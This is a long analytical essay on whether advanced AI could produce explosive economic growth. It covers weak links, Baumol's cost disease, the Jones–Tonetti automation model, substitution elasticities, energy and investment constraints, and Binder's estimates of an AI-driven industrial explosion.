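| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains are so large that lasting worldwide limits are hard to keep |
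| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | The economy can expand a long way first |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | 10–33% | The change probably takes 40 years at most |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statisticians would adapt to such a large change |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers can raise growth without it |
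| Customers prefer human work | 1–10% | This applies to too few tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| The laws of physics | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that at least one of them prevents explosive growth would be 43% using the lowest figure in every range and 91% using the highest. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the combined risk is lower, because an AI workforce good enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others. If AI that can do most or all tasks arrives this century, they consider explosive growth about as likely as not, and call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

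In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth will be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Potlogea and Ho are more cautious, and think that anyone who gives explosive growth less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance is too confident.

Nobody in this group expects growth to accelerate forever. Davidson says his models will stop applying before output becomes infinite, at the latest when the economy reaches physical limits, and he expects growth to slow after that. The group therefore disagrees with Hammond about how high growth gets before it slows. According to the table, the economy must become at least 65 times larger for the loop to raise growth from 10% to 30%, and about 8,000 times larger if growth starts at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that there is room for about a hundred times as much built-up land and a thousand times as much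 energy use. Unless output per acre and per kilowatt-hour rises greatly, the economy has room to grow 65-fold but not 8,000-fold, so how high growth gets depends more on the early jump from cheap AI workers than on the loop that follows.

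## Whether tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest

In some of the models that produce explosive growth, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. In practice, it often can't. For example, a building firm with a thousand AI architects can't finish more houses than its electricians can wire.

Economists and AI researchers seem to disagree more about limits of this kind than about AI's progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

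### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output no matter how much the other tasks improve. Economists often trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made these seals brittle, and the quality of its other parts could not prevent the explosion.

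Charles Jones builds his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, published in summer 2026, on the idea that tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. Taylor, the journal's managing editor, reprints the abstract in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (2026). In slides for a talk on the essay, Jones uses the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell it, and look after its buyers. Jones treats such tasks as links in a chain. If 17 of 20 links became infinitely strong, the other three would still limit the business.

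Single jobs contain weak links too. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. When σ is zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. When σ is below 1, production requires some of every task.

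Suppose σ is 0.3 and the price of a task halves. Relative to other tasks, firms then use about 23% more of it but spend about 38% less on it. As the tasks that improve fastest get cheaper, a growing share of spending therefore goes to tasks that hardly improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

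The cost disease also slows growth, because an economy's productivity growth is an average across tasks, weighted by spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks where productivity rises by 10% a year, and half to tasks where it rises by 0.5%. Overall productivity grows by about 5.3% at first. With σ at 0.3, the faster-improving tasks' share of spending falls to 21% after 20 years and 7% after 40. Overall growth drops to 2.5% and then to 1.1%, even though productivity in those tasks still rises by 10% a year.

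Computing power is the most extreme case. Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, yet are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The share fell even though businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000.

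Spending on computers rose in the 1990s even as they got cheaper, because businesses found new tasks for them fast enough to outweigh the falling price. AI could go through a similar phase. In another paper whose abstract Taylor reprints, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of using language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Whether spending on AI rises or shrinks as a share of the economy depends on how quickly AI takes over new tasks.

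According to Jones and Tonetti, total factor productivity in American agriculture grew by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, about a tenfold rise overall. In private business as a whole, it grew by 1.2% a year. But farming has shrunk to around 1% of American GDP, so another tenfold rise in its productivity would add little to total output.

Farming also shows how an economy can escape part of the cost disease. People who left farming did other work. Jones and Tonetti cite research by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller, who find that workers left mainly because machinery improved.

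### The gain from making some tasks free

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer an economy would become if machines were infinitely productive at some of its tasks. Call the output of those tasks X and the output of all the others R. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−m) = a·X^(−m) + b·R^(−m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how important each group is. Since σ is below 1, m is positive, so a larger X makes its term smaller. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of total costs. Let s be the cost share of the tasks that machines take over.

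1. At the start, the first term makes up a share s of the sum and the second makes up 1 − s.
2. As X becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero.
3. Y^(−m) therefore falls to 1 − s times its old value.
4. Raising this to the power −1/m gives the rise in output:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs, s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
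| Everything software does now | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinitely good software would make the economy only 1–6% richer. But the 2% share covers only what software does today, and people expect cheap software to matter mainly because it will do work that people do now. The second row comes closer to measuring that effect. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, making all of that work infinitely productive raises GDP by 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones's essay.

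A finite rise in productivity would bring most of this gain. GDP would rise by 14% if cognitive work became twice as productive, and by 18.9% if it became ten times as productive. Further improvements in cognitive work would add almost nothing to output.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the people and machines that used to do the cognitive work now produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, total output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work would then be 78% instead of 19%. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, this second formula gives the hundredfold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated.

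Full reallocation is optimistic, because a lawyer can't become an electrician overnight, and there may be too few tools and vehicles for twice as many electricians. The gain in output from automating cognitive work probably lies between 19% and 78%, at least if σ is 0.3. If that gain arrived along an S-curve that took 20 years to go from 10% to 90%, it would add between 1 and 3.2 percentage points to annual growth at the peak. This would be a substantial surge, but far below 30% a year. Growth would then return to its old rate unless machines began doing the remaining tasks.

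### How much past growth came from automation

Machines have kept taking over new tasks for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this has contributed to growth, using the equation

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

Baseline growth combines people's own improvement at their tasks with every other source of productivity. For American private business since 1950, the estimates are −0.1% for the baseline, 0.35 for capital's share and 3.6 percentage points for the machines' advantage. Together, they imply growth of about 1.2% a year, almost all of it from machines.

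A baseline near zero is consistent with people being better educated today than in 1950, because official TFP figures already exclude the effect of education. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today, working without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one in 1950.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only on the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, when it actually rose to 42%. The equation multiplies the machines' advantage by that share, so their progress eventually adds very little to TFP growth. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears, and TFP rises by about 12% instead of more than doubling.

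They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1987, computer manufacturing would have lost at least 20% of its TFP growth, software and retail 50%, and motor vehicles 57%. These figures are lower partly because the lost growth had less time to build up.

All these estimates depend on the share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list, for each sector, at least 100 essential tasks that existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. Then they asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and took a simple average. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

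Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which eliminates most of the guaranteed contribution of automation. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, stopping automation removes at least 57% of growth instead of 87%. The printed instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry also refer to the "fraction of farms" that have automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version.

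The estimate of how much automation contributed to past growth has also changed. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti wrote that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later TFP growth, and described the use of ChatGPT as the "weak link" in their results. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March version. The general finding that better machines raise growth much more when they also take on new tasks follows from σ being low, and is more secure than any of these numbers.

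### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti combine weak links with the feedback loop from the last section, in which output pays for research and research raises output. In their version, ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, including research.

The first simulation continues the historical pattern, in which machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. Growth in output per person starts at 2% and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. A 40-year surge from one good general-purpose technology might bring a larger gain.

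In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to mix them. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the explosion would come later than it shows even if everything else in it were right. But their newer results are slightly faster. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13% in the fast case, which the *Bayesian Investor* blog dates to 2040.

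Weak links explain why even the fast simulation takes so long. A simple growth equation with the same starting rate and strength of feedback, but no changing set of human tasks, reaches infinity after 23 years, compared with almost 40 in the full simulation. For most of those 40 years, people still do a shrinking list of tasks, which limit output until machines take over the last of them.

### What happens to the last tasks

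The long-run growth rate depends on tasks that make up only a few percent of the total. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about these tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work. Everything that machines do becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to labour. Growth therefore surges temporarily, then settles well below today's rate. They chose the 0.5% figure by "introspection", but the long-run rate would be low for any plausible pace of human improvement.

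If machines eventually do every task, no weak links remain to slow the feedback loop, and growth explodes.

In the remaining case, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, because cheaper machines lower it as much as automation of new tasks raises it. Growth can then settle at a constant rate.

In the slower simulation, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth statistics from this century might therefore not help predict whether growth will later collapse, settle or explode. Self-driving cars illustrate how hard the last tasks can be to predict. Jones points out that robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

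For the case in which growth settles, Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula. Let g be growth in output per person and n be population growth, so that total output grows at g + n. Higher output pays for more research and more machines, which raise output per person Φ times as fast as total output. Therefore

g = Φ(g + n), which gives g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If it is 1 or more and the population is growing, there is no steady rate and growth keeps accelerating. Below 1, the balanced growth rate is:

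| Φ | Population grows 1% a year | Population grows 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 9.5% |

The table makes it harder to defend Hammond's expectation that growth will settle at a higher steady rate. With population growth of 1%, a steady rate between 2% and 5% requires Φ to lie between 0.67 and 0.83. If Φ is slightly below that range, growth ends up below its old rate, and if Φ is slightly above it, growth reaches levels no rich country has ever sustained. If the population stops growing, the steady rate is zero for any Φ below 1.

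Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer pattern. Growth under the historical pattern therefore rises to 19% a year in the very long run, although it reaches only 2.5% by 2075. The historical estimate is close to 1, the threshold above which growth eventually explodes. With everything else unchanged, a long-run capital share of 38% instead of 36% would push Φ just above that threshold. The capital share was already 42% in 2023.

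A higher steady rate is possible in this framework, but only in a narrow case between much more extreme ones. Hammond could reply that if growth takes centuries to reach its final rate, nobody alive today will see it. Growth that rises slowly from 2% to 3% over a lifetime would look much like the future he describes. But it would not include a temporary surge, because growth in the historical simulation rises slowly and keeps rising.

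### The evidence on substitution

Almost everything above depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule for Φ based on today's growth and the current pace of automation:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

If the number of people grows by 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7% and output grows by 3%, then σ = 0.3 gives a Φ of about 0.98. Φ falls to about 0.8 when σ is 0.1, and growth settles near 4%, but it rises to 1.3 when σ is 0.5, and growth explodes. All three values of σ are within or close to the range economists consider plausible.

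Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Most studies instead estimate how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4–0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5–0.7.

These numbers are upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms can use more machines in tasks that are already automated, or give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, but σ includes only the first, because it holds the division of tasks fixed. If the review's figure of 0.3 is right, σ should be below that, which would weaken the feedback and make the gains from partial automation even smaller.

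The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1, since the share should rise as computers become much cheaper if σ is above 1. This is only indirect evidence, because the share reflects both falling prices and the spread of computers into new tasks, and it both rose and fell within 40 years.

Some models assume that AI replaces labour perfectly. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes this as a special case, but finds that it requires an elasticity of substitution between labour and automation far above existing measurements. Those measurements come from machines that could do only certain tasks, so they may be a poor guide to an AI that could do almost all tasks.

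The elasticity may also change with AI's costs. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, note that training or adapting a model for a task is a fixed cost, which a firm pays once however often it uses the model. AI therefore has a greater advantage in tasks firms do on a large scale. In their theory, these costs determine how easily AI can replace labour, and they estimate the costs for computer vision. A single σ taken from past data could then be too high or too low. The formula also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because economists estimate σ from moderate changes in wages and prices but here apply it to an infinite change in productivity.

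### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

The most direct criticism of Jones and Tonetti's forecast is that it is based on machines that were much less general than AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds their account of past growth very reasonable but sees nothing particularly "AI" about the model. Writing about the January version, he suggests several changes, most of which would make growth faster.

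One concerns the direction of research. In the simulations, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task at once. Coey expects companies to work hardest on improving machines at the tasks that hold the rest back, because those tasks command the highest prices. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports him with a model in which automation depends on data. In the model, when tasks can't easily replace one another, investment goes disproportionately to those with the least data. Automation then keeps spreading, and its effect on capital's share of income outweighs that of the cost disease.

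The incentive Coey describes isn't new. For decades, high wages for nurses and electricians have given people a reason to try to automate their work, and the historical data already reflect this. Some tasks may remain despite these efforts because they are hard to automate. But the reward for automating them grows as other tasks become cheaper. If all cognitive work were free, the remaining tasks would account for all costs instead of two thirds, so research on automating them would pay better than it ever has.

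Coey also proposes a separate category for digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. This could relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. But capital in Jones and Tonetti's model already includes AI, and firms can build as much of it as they can afford. Adding digital workers changes the forecast only if they can do tasks that other machines could not, or if they improve faster. Adding another term to the equation therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how soon AI can do the remaining work.

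His point about AI that improves itself is harder to answer. Because the model has only one kind of idea, it can't represent AI research that speeds up further AI research, although the model by Davidson and colleagues can. But research also has weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises an argument by Benjamin Jones that a few hard-to-improve research steps can limit what AI adds to the flow of ideas.

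Coey adds that AI may change numbers the model treats as fixed, such as how much each new discovery depends on earlier ones. If AI makes it easier to find and combine old research, progress could be faster than expected from past data. He offers no estimate, and admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey accepts the model but disputes its inputs. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast simulation he discusses. He argues that σ stops mattering for human work once people are no longer the weak links, so growth depends mainly on how soon general-purpose robots can do what a typical person does. He expects this around 2030, and reads the slow simulation as putting it in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference accounts for nearly all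 of the disagreement about growth.

McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began applying what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of this change. McCluskey cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. He believes the pattern will extend to physical work, because robots now mostly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering.

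The evidence for cognitive work is strong, and a forecast based on the average pace of automation since 1950 could easily miss a change this fast. Whether the change will extend to physical work is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for decades for tasks such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He cites research on robot dexterity, but a robot that handles objects well in a laboratory is still far from doing an electrician's work cheaply and reliably.

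If he is right about robots, the cost disease will persist, and spending will move to whatever is still scarce once human labour no longer is. He expects energy to be among the next weak links.

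## Whether the physical economy could grow 30% a year with cheap energy

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond says he can't picture growth of 30% a year lasting even with cheap fusion power, his most generous assumption, but he gives no calculation. The value of cheap energy depends first on how much the economy spends on energy now.

### What free energy would be worth

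Americans spent about $1.5 trillion on energy in 2024, or 5.2% of GDP, according to September 2026 figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The share peaked at 13.3% in 1981 and has averaged about 7% since 2000. The EIA calculates spending by multiplying the energy people use by the price they pay for it (*Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents*, 2025). The total therefore includes the cost of power lines and filling stations, which a fusion reactor would not make cheaper.

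Suppose all of this energy became free anyway. The formula from the last section, for tasks that become infinitely productive, gives the one-time rise in output:

| Energy's share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% (2024) | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 7.0% (average since 2000) | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| 13.3% (1981) | 6.3% | 15.3% |

An economy growing 30% a year gains 5.5% in about eleven weeks. Even if everyone who supplies energy moved to other, equally productive work, free energy would add only 8–11% to output at energy's current share of the economy.

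The United States has already experienced a milder fall in energy costs. Between 1981 and 1998, energy spending fell from 13.3% to 5.8% of GDP, as prices dropped and the energy needed per dollar of output fell by 28%. Productivity growth stayed slow for most of those years.

The usual reply is that very cheap energy would create new uses for energy that a list of today's spending leaves out. J. Storrs Hall argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that many expected technologies never came because energy use stopped growing. Americans did use less energy per person in 2025 than in 1970. With nearly free power, people could grow food indoors and supply deserts with desalinated seawater. The economist Eli Dourado has also written about the potential uses of abundant energy.

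The formula can be badly wrong, as it would have been for steam power. Income from steam engines was 0.1% of British national income in the late eighteenth century, so the formula would have valued free steam power at 0.1% of output at most. By Crafts's estimates, steam added about 21 percentage points to productivity, though this took a century and a half.

Even with a generous allowance for new uses, free energy would raise output only once. If it also made another 20% of everything the economy buys free, output would rise by 13–33%, at most 13 months of growth at 30% a year. Dourado himself doubts that AI will bring a growth revolution. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, he cites regulation and complicated physical work in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of American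 GDP. The same essay cites the 1954 hope that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s.

### How much the economy would have to invest

Growth also takes buildings and machines. If the capital stock K has to grow as fast as output Y, the economy must add gK to it each year and replace the fraction δ that wears out. Dividing by output gives

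investment as a share of output = (g + δ) × K/Y

K/Y is the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output. The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Growth per year | K/Y = 2.5 | K/Y = 1.5 | K/Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 52.5% | 35% |

A ratio of 2.5 is roughly right for a rich country today, and the 20% in the first row is close to what the United States actually invests. At that ratio, growing 30% a year would require investing 87.5% of output. That would leave an eighth of output for consumption, down from about four fifths, and consumption would take seven years of 30% growth to return to its original level. Even if all output were invested, growth could not exceed 35% a year.

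So Hammond is right about an economy that uses capital the way today's does. Cheap energy changes this conclusion only if it lowers the capital needed to produce each dollar of output.

Better technology could lower the ratio of capital to output. If capital grew by 10% a year and output by 30%, the ratio would halve in about four years. But that would require total factor productivity to grow by about 26% a year, five times the rate in American factories during the 1920s, their best decade.

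The other possibility is to build different kinds of capital. Much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which do not make more capital. An economy made up mostly of machine shops, steel mills and power plants could have a ratio of capital to annual output of 1 or less. At a ratio of 1, 30% growth would take 35% of output, a smaller share than China invests. The feasible growth rate therefore depends on how quickly machines can produce output equal to their own value, which takes two and a half years at a ratio of 2.5 and one year at a ratio of 1.

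### How fast machines could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the physical economy could grow, using government records of what each industry buys from every other. It covers 398 American industries, with their production methods of 2017, and assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that technology doesn't otherwise improve.

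The calculation looks for the highest growth rate g at which every industry can expand together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the steel, electricity and other goods that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings that all the industries need to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for people to consume. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g. With only one industry, the largest g is the same ceiling as before, 1 divided by the capital-output ratio, minus depreciation.

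Each row of the table adds a cost to those above it. The rates are converted to ordinary annual percentages.

| What the estimate includes | Growth at today's operating hours | Growth with factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 67% | 101% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% | 80% |
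| Consumption of roughly half of output | 26% | 38% |

Binder assumes each robot costs $30,000, about as much as a car. At $30 an hour, a robot working almost nonstop does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder concludes that physical output would double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything. If half of output went to consumption, growth would be just under 30% at today's operating hours and above 30% if factories never closed. Binder thinks robots would run them more or less continuously, so his figures suggest that 30% growth is possible, but only by a small margin.

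He also writes in the essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. But in his own tables, with factories staffed around the clock and everything reinvested, that rise lowers growth from 120% to 58%, before any of the other deductions.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gave growth of only about 7% a year when each AI worker needed a $100,000 robot. But this assumed that the economy saves 20% of its income. If it saved all of its income, the formula would give 36%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Binder's choice of industries, since the formula uses averages for the whole American economy, including houses and offices.

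Binder lists other estimates that assume full automation and also give a doubling time of about a year, including Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 work on an "industrial explosion".

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changing how the economy produces things would shorten its doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Builders could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy will soon be many times larger. Some old methods would become attractive again if cheap robots could do the work. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton. Binder is most confident about the savings from removing people, and less sure about the other changes,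 including how far engineers could cut the durability of machines.

Some people expect much faster growth still. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. An engineer who commented on Binder's third part calculated a doubling time of about five weeks by assuming that all machines were a fifth of their normal size, since many industrial processes run faster when they are smaller. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way. Nobody has built an economy of either kind, so these figures are much more speculative than Binder's.

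### Getting there from today's economy

The United States could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it produces too few capital goods. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today, and construction accounts for almost 20%, compared with 5%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest route from one to the other without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest to double. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double once and another 2.3 to double again.

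Those times correspond to growth of about 17% a year at first and 35% a year afterwards. Binder considers energy the best single measure of the size of the whole economy. If he is right, growth would stay below 30% for the first four years after full automation and then rise above it.

Exponential growth makes the size of the starting investment less important. In a simpler calculation, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, roughly what the country now spends on structures and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

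These are the fastest possible routes, and they assume a single planner who always knows what to build next. Real investors would overbuild some industries and neglect others. The model also starts once AI can do every job, including physical ones. A writer who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

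Binder argues that if one task in 20 resists automation, production can still grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because workers from the other 19 can move to that task. At 30% a year, that growth would take about eleven years. But it depends on nearly everyone retraining. If nobody moved, production could rise only 3.6-fold under the formula from the last section with σ at 0.3, which is about five years of growth at 30%.

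### Energy, materials and building time

Energy matters far more in this kind of economy than you would expect from its 5% share of spending, because power plants take a lot of capital and everything else depends on them. If Binder's economy gave up fossil fuels, its maximum growth rate would fall from 120% to 65% a year with nuclear power, or to 57% with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. These figures don't account for delays and consumption. If those reduce growth in the same proportion as in the table above, an economy running on nuclear power would grow by about 26% a year.

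Cheap fusion could therefore raise growth from slightly below 30% to around 40%. But the reactors would have to be cheap and quick to build. A reactor as expensive as a fission plant would not help much, even though fusion fuel costs very little.

Oil is the raw material most likely to run short. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Metals are less of a problem. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment per ton after the economy has doubled several times, as companies turn to poorer ores. But mining is only about 1% of output, so the annual growth rate, which is above 100%, falls by only a couple of percentage points.

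Land and sunlight set more distant limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that built-up land could expand a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, the economy would use up that room in about 18 years, unless people used land more intensively. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Energy use would reach that limit in about 30 years if it grew as fast as output.

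Construction time limits growth in a different way, because capital produces nothing while builders are still putting it together. Suppose machines produce a times their own value each year, all of it goes into new machines, and these take τ years to come into use. Ignoring wear, the growth rate r satisfies

r = a × e^(−rτ)

If a is 1, machines reproduce their value in a year. The table shows the resulting growth, and what happens if the machines are ten times as productive.

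| Delay before new capital works | Growth with a = 1 | Growth with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 102% | about 1,320% |
| Two years | 53% | about 200% |
| Five years | 30% | about 77% |

A long delay between investment and production takes away most of the benefit of better machines. But the economy can still grow 30% a year with an average delay of five years if machines reproduce their value in one year. Most factories take only one or two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay is also shorter than the construction time, because builders install some of the materials near the end.

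Some steps in production can't go much faster however many robots work on them. Concrete has to harden, crops and cell cultures have to grow, and engineers in a new chip factory need time to adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Chips are a small part of Binder's modelled economy by value, but all its robots depend on them. His model of the transition groups American industry into 71 broad sectors, so it could easily miss a shortage in a specialised part of one. If chip factories took several years to reach full output, they could hold back the first few doublings even though they hardly affect the long-run rate.

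### Discoveries that have to wait for experiments

Binder's economy grows by copying existing machines, so unlike the feedback loop from research, it doesn't depend on discoveries. Some kinds of research have sped up much more than others. For example, AI has now settled several famous problems in mathematics, where proofs don't require a laboratory.

Biology is slower because finding out what a new enzyme does takes laboratory work, and making use of it takes much more. The Gradient gives a simple example of research that consists of summarising papers and moving liquids between test tubes. If AI does the summarising instantly, someone still has to move the liquids before there is anything new to write about. Robots could take over that task, but the work would still be limited by how fast cells divide.

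Suppose AI designs a better battery material in a day, instead of the five years chemists would have needed. Engineers then spend a year testing whether it survives repeated charging. Building a factory takes another year, and owners replace their batteries over the next ten. The whole process takes 12 years instead of 17, although the discovery was almost two thousand times faster.

Delays like these don't necessarily slow growth, because thousands of discoveries can go through the same stages at once. They matter when researchers need the results of one step before they can take the next. If each round of discovery, testing and use takes a year, growth of 30% a year requires each round to raise output by 30%. A five-year round would have to raise output 3.7-fold, and a ten-year round almost 14-fold.

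Benjamin Jones, the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, makes this argument with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Any set of facts fits many theories, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. If an AI needed a bigger collider to test its theories, the results would take years. The present collider took 14 years from approval to first operation, long enough for an economy growing 30% a year to become almost 40 times larger.

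Particle physics is an extreme case, and few products depend on it. Software and chip design, which matter most for the supply of AI workers, have much shorter cycles. AI could also choose experiments better and run more of them at once. Experiments are therefore likely to slow progress in medicine and new materials more than progress in AI itself.

### Faster travel and better services

Building more of the same machines gives people more of the same goods, which is little help for some purposes. Jones gives the example of travel. Self-driving cars replace the driver and could let passengers work or sleep on the way, but doubling the number of them in a city wouldn't get people across town any sooner, and the extra traffic might slow them down. He says much the same about mending a broken bone or eating a good meal.

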